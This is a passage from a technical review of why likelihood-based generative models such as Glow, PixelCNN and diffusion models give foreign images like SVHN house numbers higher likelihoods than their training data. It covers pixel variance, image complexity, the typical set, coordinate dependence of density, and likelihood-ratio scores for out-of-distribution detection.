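Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels. (They print 0.0064 as the variance, but the change in pixel variance they report fits a standard deviation of 0.0064.) The noise raised the average pixel variance of SVHN only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the noisy SVHN images now scored lower than CIFAR-10 under Glow.

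Kim and Yoon ran a similar experiment with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random image from the training distribution gets a higher likelihood than a random foreign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that foreign images usually score higher. As they increased the noise added to the SVHN images, AUROC rose from a low value to nearly 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels.

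Pixel variance therefore cannot determine the order in ordinary Glow. The general formula with the full matrices fits this result better than the version with channel variances. Noise this faint barely changes the variance of each pixel, but it can greatly increase the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are close to zero in smooth images. If the log-likelihood curves steeply in those directions, a little noise lowers it a lot. Lu and colleagues instead see the reversal as one case of a general tendency for simple images to score higher.

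### SVHN as the foreign collection

Much of this evidence relies on SVHN, which is suitable because its images have the same format as CIFAR-10's but entirely different subjects. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found that SVHN's official training and test images do not come from the same distribution.

Xiao and colleagues compared the SVHN training and test sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a pretrained network extracts from them. Two random sets of 10,000 training images had a distance of 3.3, but a training set and a test set of that size had a distance of 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. A diffusion model and a variational autoencoder trained on the SVHN training images also gave higher likelihoods to the test images than to the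 training images, which suggests that the test images are easier to model. Xiao and colleagues proposed combining the training and test sets and splitting them again at random, which removed the discrepancy.

Nalisnick and colleagues used the SVHN test images, so this flaw probably widened their gap. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with CIFAR-10, so we don't know how much the flaw contributed. It cannot explain reversals that do not involve SVHN, such as MNIST scoring better than Fashion-MNIST, or CIFAR-10 scoring better than ImageNet.

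### Simpler models and other architectures

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected that the variance of single pixels does not capture how pixels vary together. In their example, a sphere sits in the hole of a ring. The two have the same mean and the sphere varies less along each axis, but they do not overlap. They also showed that a network with only three hidden units could distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN with more than 95% accuracy on each. Such separation alone does not refute Nalisnick and colleagues, because a model can assign high density to a region that contains none of its training images.

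Their comparison of density models is more informative. They tried a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, masked autoregressive flows (MAF), which transform each pixel value using those before it, and a more flexible design called a block neural autoregressive flow (BNAF). Both types of flow use fully connected networks, unlike Glow, which uses convolutions. The table gives average log-likelihoods, where higher means more likely.

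| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | AUROC | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian | 5,060 | −199,300 | 1.0 | 294 | −31 | 0.865 |
| MAF, 5 layers | 2,088 | −7,240 | 1.0 | 613 | −517 | 0.918 |
| MAF, 10 layers | 4,776 | −1,471 | 1.0 | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.735 |
| BNAF | – | – | – | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.5 |

The Gaussian result shows the weak step in the variance explanation. A Gaussian is equivalent to a constant-volume flow, and its log-density is exactly quadratic, so the expansion involves no approximation. Yet the Gaussian ranks SVHN far below CIFAR-10. SVHN images must therefore differ from CIFAR-10 images in combinations of pixel values that hardly vary within CIFAR-10, and the channel variances don't capture such differences.

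The reversal is therefore not inevitable. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the two models that fit the clothes best were the worst at separating them from digits, and BNAF failed completely. Its AUROC rose to 0.83 when Just and Ghosal first rotated the data onto its principal axes, and to 0.991 when they also kept only the first 100 of the 784 axes. Because the rotation preserves all distances, it leaves the true density unchanged, so the failure came at least partly from how the network learned.

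Other evidence points to architecture. Kim and Yoon cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed reducing the problem by changing which parts of the image each layer of a flow transforms. Lu and colleagues found that even an untrained Glow ranked CIFAR-10 images somewhat like a trained one, with a rank correlation of 0.48. For PixelCNN++ the correlation was 0.02, so its ranking came almost entirely from training.

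### The choice of prior

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue that a single Gaussian over z is a poor match for data that forms separate clusters. Because a flow is continuous and invertible, it cannot split the Gaussian into separate pieces. It has to leave regions of fairly high density connecting the clusters, and foreign images may land there.

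They demonstrated this with two clusters of points in the plane. A flow with a standard Gaussian gave the training points an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and points in the empty space between the clusters −4.87. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the log-likelihood of the points in the gap fell to −40.11.

For images, they trained on Fashion-MNIST trousers and sneakers and assigned each class its own Gaussian, with the two centres far apart. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits under Glow rose from 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits less likely than the clothes. A standard Glow trained on sneakers alone gave the digits an average of only 1,595, so modelling a narrower set of images does not fully explain the improvement.

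Kamoi and Kobayashi also repeated the second-order analysis with one expansion per cluster. The result then depends on how far each image lies from the centre of its nearest cluster, rather than on the collection's spread around its overall mean. The digits lay farther from their nearest centres than the clothes did. Kamoi and Kobayashi criticised the original analysis for treating the whole training set as one broad Gaussian, since images with the same mean and a smaller variance can still look completely different.

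A generative classifier with a Gaussian for each class already has such a mixture, but Ardizzone and colleagues found that plain training lets the class centres collapse together. Kamoi and Kobayashi fixed the centres 100 units apart for Glow, with a standard deviation of 1. Their remedy also worked poorly on photographs. Whole CIFAR-10 classes were too varied, so they trained on one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, and even then the mixture lowered Glow's likelihoods for SVHN only a little.

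### Newer models

Better generative models have not removed the reversal. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested continuous flows trained by flow matching, a recent method in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to images. They shrank the CelebA portraits to 32 by 32 pixels because enlarging the smaller images would have blurred them and made them easy to distinguish. The table shows the AUROC of the plain likelihood.

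| Trained on | Against CIFAR-10 | Against SVHN | Against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | – | 0.999 |
| CelebA | 0.728 | 0.179 | – |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 90% of random pairs, and its likelihoods did not separate faces from CIFAR-10 images at all. As in 2018, the model trained on SVHN did not have this problem. Bomatter and colleagues used the official SVHN test images, so the flaw Xiao and colleagues found may affect these numbers too.

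Ding and colleagues got CIFAR-10 images to score higher than SVHN images, as expected, by modelling features instead of pixels. They passed each image through a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 and fitted the diffusion model to the features just before the network's output. The likelihood then separated the two datasets much better, but it relied on features that a discriminative classifier had learned.

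## Image detail and local pixel patterns as the main source of likelihood

Photographs of house numbers are mostly flat colour, and flat colour takes few bits to encode whatever the image depicts. Several research groups concluded that this is why models assign high likelihoods to such images even when they come from outside the training distribution. On their account, an image's likelihood depends mainly on how much fine detail it contains and only weakly on its subject.

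### Likelihood as code length

An image's −log₂ p(x) is its code length in bits, which an autoregressive model divides among the pixels. In a patch of clear sky, the neighbouring pixels might let the model give the correct value a probability of 0.7, so encoding it takes 0.5 bits. In grass, the next value might be any of 40 equally likely levels, which takes 5.3 bits. If a 32 by 32 colour image is half sky and half grass, the grass takes about 91% of the bits. Raising the share of sky to 60% shortens the code by almost 1,500 bits, over 400 times the information in the class label.

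Neighbouring pixels tend to match in images as different as walls and faces, so a model that learned this from animals and vehicles can also give house numbers a high likelihood. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested how much of Glow's likelihood such a simple regularity can reproduce. They computed the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, used a histogram of these differences to estimate their probabilities, and summed the log-probabilities over each image. The sum is not a proper likelihood, but it ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images much as Glow did, with a rank correlation above 0.83. Small Glow models restricted to patches of 8 by 8 pixels came even closer, with a correlation above 0.95.

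The choice of training images made little difference to how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glows on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100, on SVHN, and on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large general collection. The rank correlation between the likelihoods from any two models was above 0.96. This fits the one-sided reversal, since models trained on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN give higher likelihoods to the smoother SVHN images.

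### Input complexity and a corrected score

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez et al., 2019) measures an image's complexity with ordinary lossless compressors. The method saves each image as a PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF file and divides the file size in bits, without the header, by the number of pixel values. The result, L(x), is in bits per dimension, the same unit as the model's negative log-likelihood.

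Across twelve datasets scored with Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

These correlations cover all the datasets, including one of plain colours and one of random pixels. PixelCNN++ averaged 0.25 bits per dimension on the plain colours, 2.21 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 8.22 on the random pixels. Extremes like these can produce a strong correlation even if the relationship among ordinary photographs is weaker.

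In another experiment, Serrà and colleagues averaged random-pixel images over larger and larger blocks, from 2 by 2 pixels up to the whole image, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. None of these images shows an object, so a change in what the images depict cannot explain the rise.

To correct for complexity, they subtract the file size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

A higher S means the image is more likely to be foreign. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 under a general-purpose compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.2. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its S is −0.8, against −1.6 for the photograph. The model saves fewer bits over the compressor on the house number, as expected for an image unlike its training data. A compressor implicitly gives each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its code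 length, so S is also a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor and the model.

The table shows AUROC for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. For file size and S, higher values count as foreign.

| Foreign images | Likelihood | File size alone | S with PNG | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.787 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.683 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.794 | 0.863 |
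| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.953 | 0.931 |

File size alone gives almost the same result as the likelihood for SVHN, but not for faces and traffic signs. These images tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet Glow usually gives them lower likelihoods. The likelihood must therefore contain some information about the training distribution that file size does not.

Serrà and colleagues compared the foreign images with the model's own training images, which may have made detection look easier. CIFAR-10 test images, treated as foreign, got an AUROC of 0.618 with FLIF, though they should have been indistinguishable from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.5. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the PNG version with test images and got 0.754 for SVHN, close to the original 0.787, so most of the improvement did not depend on using training images. But the correction made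 detection worse where plain likelihood already worked. For a Glow trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set, it lowered AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. The extra detail in CIFAR-10 images had made them easy to detect, and subtracting file size removes much of that signal.

### How coupling layers learn local patterns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the network. They studied Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow of the same type. Both consist largely of coupling layers, which split the values of an image into two parts. The layer leaves one part, x_id, unchanged and uses it to transform the other:

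y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The layer's volume term is the sum of the s values, so training favours large s. But a large s also magnifies x_change + t, which moves z away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers log p(z). The layer can use a large s without this penalty only if −t predicts x_change accurately. For example, if the prediction error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the layer can scale by 100 instead of 10 and produce the same output. This adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the log-likelihood for each value.

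A flow therefore gives an image a high likelihood when its layers can predict one part of the image from the other. The standard checkerboard arrangement makes this easy, because each predicted pixel has neighbours in the unchanged part. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on images of clothes also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well. Its scale values were largest in the background and in patches of uniform colour.

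They found a second mechanism when they replaced the checkerboard mask with one that split the image into top and bottom halves, so that each layer had to predict one half from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but the next two reconstructed their halves of an unfamiliar digit almost perfectly. A network trained only on images of clothes cannot predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, where the second layer could use it.

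Two changes to the network made these shortcuts harder to use. One made information pass through several layers before it could help predict the region it came from. The other sent the information in the network that computes s and t through a narrow layer of, for example, 10 or 50 units. With either change, a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothes higher average likelihoods than digits. Models trained on CelebA also improved, but still gave slightly higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. The shortcuts thus account for part of the reversal on photographs.

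Kirichenko and colleagues also argue that the training objective does not determine which images from outside the training distribution get high likelihoods. For any model with bounded density, there is another that assigns the same density to every training image and an arbitrarily high density to a chosen set of other images, taking the extra probability from elsewhere. Both models have the same training loss, so which kind training produces depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

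A flow can tell some image datasets apart when trained to do so. One trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA separated the two, but this did not carry over to SVHN, which still received about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

Schirrmeister and colleagues provide further evidence that architecture matters. They replaced the convolutions in Glow, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers. When they trained both versions on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST images rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the fully connected version was a worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

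In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) attribute less of the problem to the models. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a short random code into an image while a second network tries to distinguish its output from real images. They computed the density of each generated image from its code and the generator's derivatives, then trained another network to predict that density from the pixels. On MNIST, the images with the highest predicted density were all 1s.

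They consider this a correct estimate. The 1s in MNIST are closely aligned and look alike, so their share of the probability is concentrated in a small volume, where the density is high. But the 1s still ranked highest when Krusinga and colleagues removed them from the training set. The true density of a collection without 1s should be very low at a typical 1, so here the high values must come from how the networks generalise.

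### Fine and coarse scales in Glow

Glow processes an image at several scales. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' version, the first scale works on a 16 by 16 grid, sends part of its output directly to z, and passes the rest to the second scale, which does the same on an 8 by 8 grid. The last scale works on a 4 by 4 grid. Each scale has its own latent density and volume term, so the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions. The table shows the AUROC of each contribution for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

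| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

The last scale alone detects SVHN well, but the first two scales' contributions vary much more between images and dominate the total log-likelihood. These contributions also depend little on the training set. For models trained on different datasets, the average correlation was 0.99 for the full log-likelihood and 0.26 for the last scale's contribution.

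To see what each scale encodes, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-scale code of one image with the earlier codes of another and ran the flow backwards. The object in the result came from the image that supplied the last-scale code. In another test, they fixed the last-scale code and adjusted the earlier codes to maximise the likelihood. The global shape remained, but the fine structure blurred away.

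The last scale was much less useful for CIFAR-100, where its AUROC of 0.600 was only modestly better than chance. CIFAR-100 images are similar in detail to CIFAR-10 images and overlap with them in subject.

### Density and detail in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which have neither coupling layers nor a fixed pixel order, show the same pattern. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which these models give the highest densities. They generated an image as usual down to a chosen noise level, then completed it along a deterministic path toward high density, without the random noise of ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10, they compared each result with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image, none of which had a higher likelihood.

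The high-density images looked unrealistic. Starting the deterministic path at a low noise level gave blurry pictures, a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and a high level gave nearly blank images. The training data contained no cartoons. Cartoons keep the outlines of objects but replace texture with flat areas, so they take few bits to encode.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred 256-by-256-pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. The correlation between negative log-likelihood and compressed file size was 97% across 1,344 images, with 192 at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur. The strongest blur leaves almost no detail in a face, so much of the correlation comes from the blur. The result does not show that file size predicts likelihood as well among unaltered photographs.

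In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) compared an image's negative log-density at each noise level with the PNG size of the finished picture, a test that does not depend on added blur. They used EDM2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, which works on a compressed representation of the image. The correlation peaked at 84% at an intermediate noise level and was weaker for the nearly noise-free representation. Even at the peak, file size accounts for only about 71% of the variance in negative log-density.

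The same paper changes the density during generation and observes what happens to the picture. The method, called density guidance, adjusts the sampling path so that the image ends near a chosen quantile q of the log-density. In practice, it multiplies the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, by

η = 1 + √(2D) Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ ∇log p(x)‖²

Here D is the number of values, σ is the current noise level, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the q-quantile of a standard Gaussian. At q = 0.5 the factor is 1, which gives ordinary sampling. At high noise levels the denominator is close to D, so for 3,072 values q = 0.99 gives a factor of about 1.06. With the starting noise and the prompt or class held fixed, a higher q gave smoother pictures and a lower q gave richer texture, while the subject stayed recognisably the same. These controls make this stronger evidence than a correlation between separate photographs.

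The evidence lower bound, which most diffusion classifiers use, is also sensitive to detail. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that input complexity strongly affects the bound's terms at low noise levels. It proposes a likelihood ratio that corrects for this, much as S does for flows.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) developed a more direct way to get a density from such models, which *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes and extends. Their network outputs −log p for a noisy image at a given noise level. Training matches the derivatives of this output with respect to the image and the noise level to the data. Matching only the image derivative would leave an unknown constant at each noise level. The noise-level derivative links these constants, and their value is fixed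 because the density at very high noise is close to a known Gaussian. Unlike JEM, their model gives bits per dimension directly.

The bias toward simple images persists with a very small training set. Lu and colleagues trained Glow and iGPT, an autoregressive transformer, on a single CIFAR-10 image, chosen because the ordinary versions of the models gave it the lowest density. Both models still gave higher densities to many simple images they had not been trained on.

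### Class information that remains

These results could suggest that likelihood ignores what an image depicts. The best evidence for this comes from a test in which Schirrmeister and colleagues separated texture from shape using a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and so how much fine detail there is. The phases give the positions of the waves and largely determine where edges and objects appear. The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

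The result describes how the total likelihood varies between images. The likelihood could still contain class information, because the class accounts for so few bits. Suppose the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of 1,500 bits and a correlation of −0.96 with file size. The part that file size does not explain would still have a standard deviation of 1,500 × √(1 − 0.96²), or 420 bits, which is more than a hundred times the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

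Likelihood can also differ between classes because the classes differ in detail, as with the 1s in MNIST. Karczewski and colleagues found that the distribution of log-likelihoods varies considerably between ImageNet classes, with a clear difference between "fox" and "whistle". A single likelihood threshold for all classes would therefore reject images from some classes more often than from others.

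Image detail affects a generative classifier's decision only where the class models need different numbers of bits to encode it, because equal numbers cancel when the classes are compared. Fur, for instance, may take fewer bits under a model of cats than under a model of trucks. This difference helps identify the class, but it can come from texture alone, as in the frog images of Ardizzone and colleagues.

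### Densities of deep features

If the problem lies in pixels rather than in density models themselves, the same flow should do better on inputs that describe the subject more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by passing each image through EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet, and training a RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features instead of the pixels. The table compares the AUROC of the pixel and feature versions.

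| Trained on | Foreign images | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement, since the images have 3,072 values, less than twice as many as the features. The remaining difference is that the features leave out much of the image detail that doesn't matter for recognising objects, which EfficientNet learned to discard by training on labelled photographs. The density model therefore uses its capacity to model the differences that do matter instead of texture. As with the classifier features of Ding and colleagues, discriminative training determined which information was kept.

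Even so, detection was far from perfect for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, because their likelihoods overlapped considerably. A model that works with features can also still favor simple images. Lu and colleagues tested I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels. The images it gave high density were also smoother and easier to compress.

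## Why density is a poor test of membership, and the scores proposed instead

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, yet it never generates a house number. This is possible because a region of very high density holds almost no probability if its volume is small enough. Some researchers argue that rejecting images whose likelihood falls below a threshold is the wrong test even with a perfect model, while others think it would work if the models were accurate.

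### Typical samples of a Gaussian

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, shows how far density and probability can come apart. Its log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so the sample lies about √3,072, or 55.4, from the origin. Its log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin, a difference of 0.72 bits per dimension.

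Samples nearly always lie close to this distance. The sum of squares has a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or 78, so the log-density has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The log-density at the origin is 39 standard deviations above the average. Samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A ball with half the typical radius has 2^(−3,072) of the volume of the full ball, and the density inside it is at most 2^(2,216) times higher than at the typical distance, which is far too little to make up for the smaller volume.

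A detector that rejects the 5% of samples with the lowest density would accept every point within about 56.6 of the origin, including the origin. The typical set better describes where the samples are. It contains the points whose −log p(x) is within a chosen margin ε of the average, which is the entropy H. For this Gaussian, it is a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin, and it excludes the origin, where the density is highest.

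### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that image models behave in the same way. The Glow they had trained on Fashion-MNIST, for example, never generates the plain black image that it scores so highly. They therefore proposed to check whether images have a typical likelihood instead of a high one. For a batch of M images, the test computes

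| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds ε. To set ε, they drew many random batches of M held-out images from the training distribution and took the value that 99% of those batches stayed below.

The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test rejected. The test wrongly rejected about 1% or 2% of batches from the training distribution.

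| Glow trained on | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A classifier has to judge each image separately, so results for large batches are of limited use. Averaging over a batch reduces the variation between images and makes a consistent shift visible. For the Gaussian, a single sample would be enough, but photographs differ much more in detail and therefore in likelihood. Most pairs of house-number images still passed the test. Batches also make it easier to hide one bad image, because an altered image among 24 ordinary ones moves the average by only 1/25 of the change in its own log-likelihood.

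Larger batches do not help if two collections have the same likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothes and the letters of the NotMNIST collection almost identical likelihoods, and the test rejected only 1% of the letter batches at every size. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of the CelebA test images, so no value of ε could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the CelebA test images. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder separated these collections better, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the images.

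Nalisnick and colleagues also tested whether a flow maps images to the shell where a Gaussian's samples lie. The test rejected only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers with the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and no batches of digits with the one trained on Fashion-MNIST. A flow does not necessarily make z exactly Gaussian, and the shell test ignores the volume term, which accounts for most of the reversal in an ordinary Glow.

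### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that neither test would be reliable even if the model matched the true density exactly. Its premise is that whether an image is unusual should not depend on how a file records it. Converting a record with an invertible function preserves all its information, so a detector that uses the exact distribution should give the same result before and after the conversion.

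Density violates this principle even in one dimension. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has the density p(x) = 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a threshold would reject 0.1 first. Now record the same quantity as z = x³. The change-of-variables formula gives

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 2x / 3x² = 2 / (3x)

The density is now 0.74 at the point that was x = 0.9 and 6.7 at the point that was x = 0.1. The order has reversed, although every value occurs as often as before, because cubing squeezes the small values together and raises their density. With z = x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish any point from the others. A typicality test fails too, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

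Le Lan and Dinh prove that the same freedom exists in any number of dimensions. For any density that is positive everywhere and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal that score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. Even if the overall distribution must remain a standard Gaussian, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. Knowing that a flow turns the data into a Gaussian therefore does not determine which images should lie near its centre.

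They also give an example with pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are nearly black. The white pixels would look unusual to a viewer, but they have the same density as the nearly black ones, because they occupy a small cube of colour values while the nearly black ones are spread over a cube a thousand times larger. Only the dark grey has a lower density, and it is hard to distinguish from the nearly black pixels.

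These results show that a perfect density does not guarantee detection, but they do not show that pixel coordinates cause the reversal for house numbers (SVHN). In the same coordinates, Just and Ghosal's full Gaussian ranked SVHN far below CIFAR-10. The proofs also concern continuous densities, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that they do not carry over directly to discrete images, although the choice of how to round or group values raises a similar problem. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete images and still shows the reversal.

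### Likelihood ratios

A ratio of two densities is the same in all coordinates, because the change-of-variables formula multiplies both densities by the same factor. This objection therefore applies to the detector, which compares p(x) with a fixed number, but not to a generative classifier's choice of class, which depends only on the ratios between class-conditional likelihoods.

Comparing p(x) with a fixed number is equivalent to thresholding its ratio to a uniform density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the optimal score if foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. Images drawn uniformly look like random pixels, not like house numbers, and Glow does give random pixels very low likelihoods.

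Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the uniform density with a second model, p₀, that captures general background statistics:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

A low ratio of p(x) to p₀(x) marks an image x as foreign. The model p₀ is trained on the same images as p, but with a random share of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%, replaced by other values. This damage is meant to destroy the objects but keep broad regularities, such as large dark areas. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution to the ratio cancels, and the ratio reflects how well the image fits what p has learned about the objects.

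The method came from work on bacterial DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a poor indicator of whether the bacterium belongs to a known class. The ratio raised AUROC for detecting unknown classes from 0.626 to 0.755. On Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood under PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, and the ratio raised AUROC against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.93. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using another out-of-distribution dataset, NotMNIST for Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-10.

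All such ratios, including the complexity-corrected score of Serrà and colleagues, depend on a guess about what foreign images look like, and a poor guess can make detection worse. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained with perturbed images as stand-ins for outliers fail on certain foreign datasets. They proposed a ratio that needs only one model and no extra training.

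### Model error and training on outliers

A badly fitting model's density can peak where there is no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Maximum likelihood fits a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the fitted density is highest at 0, but 0 is highly atypical of the data.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures on images to errors in the model's estimated density and defends the likelihood threshold. Its main premise is that no image drawn from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would be a house number. The true density of a house number under that distribution is then zero, and it stays zero under any change of coordinates, so a threshold on the true density would separate the two collections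 perfectly. Any model that gives house numbers a high density must therefore be wrong.

The error can have very little effect on the training loss. In one of their examples, a million images are possible and equally likely, while 10,000 foreign images never occur. A faulty model moves 1% of the probability from the possible images to the foreign ones. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly higher than that of each possible image, but the average negative log-likelihood of the real data rises by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect and raises the loss by only 0.0001 nats.

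The Glow results for SVHN allow a similar rough estimate. A Glow trained on SVHN uses about 6,320 bits per SVHN image, which corresponds to about 2^(6,320) typical SVHN images. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses an average of about 7,340 bits for each of these images, so it gives each a probability near 2^(−7,340). If all of them are close to this average, their total probability is about 2^(−1,020). The model would practically never generate an SVHN image, although it makes each one about 2^(3,300) times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

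Zhang and colleagues reject the typical set as a remedy, partly because the choice of that set is arbitrary. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but that sequence is not typical. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability, so neither size nor total probability gives a reason to treat all heads as the outlier. They argue that typicality tests work because the tests happen to correct for a known model error, in which certain foreign images get likelihoods that are too high.

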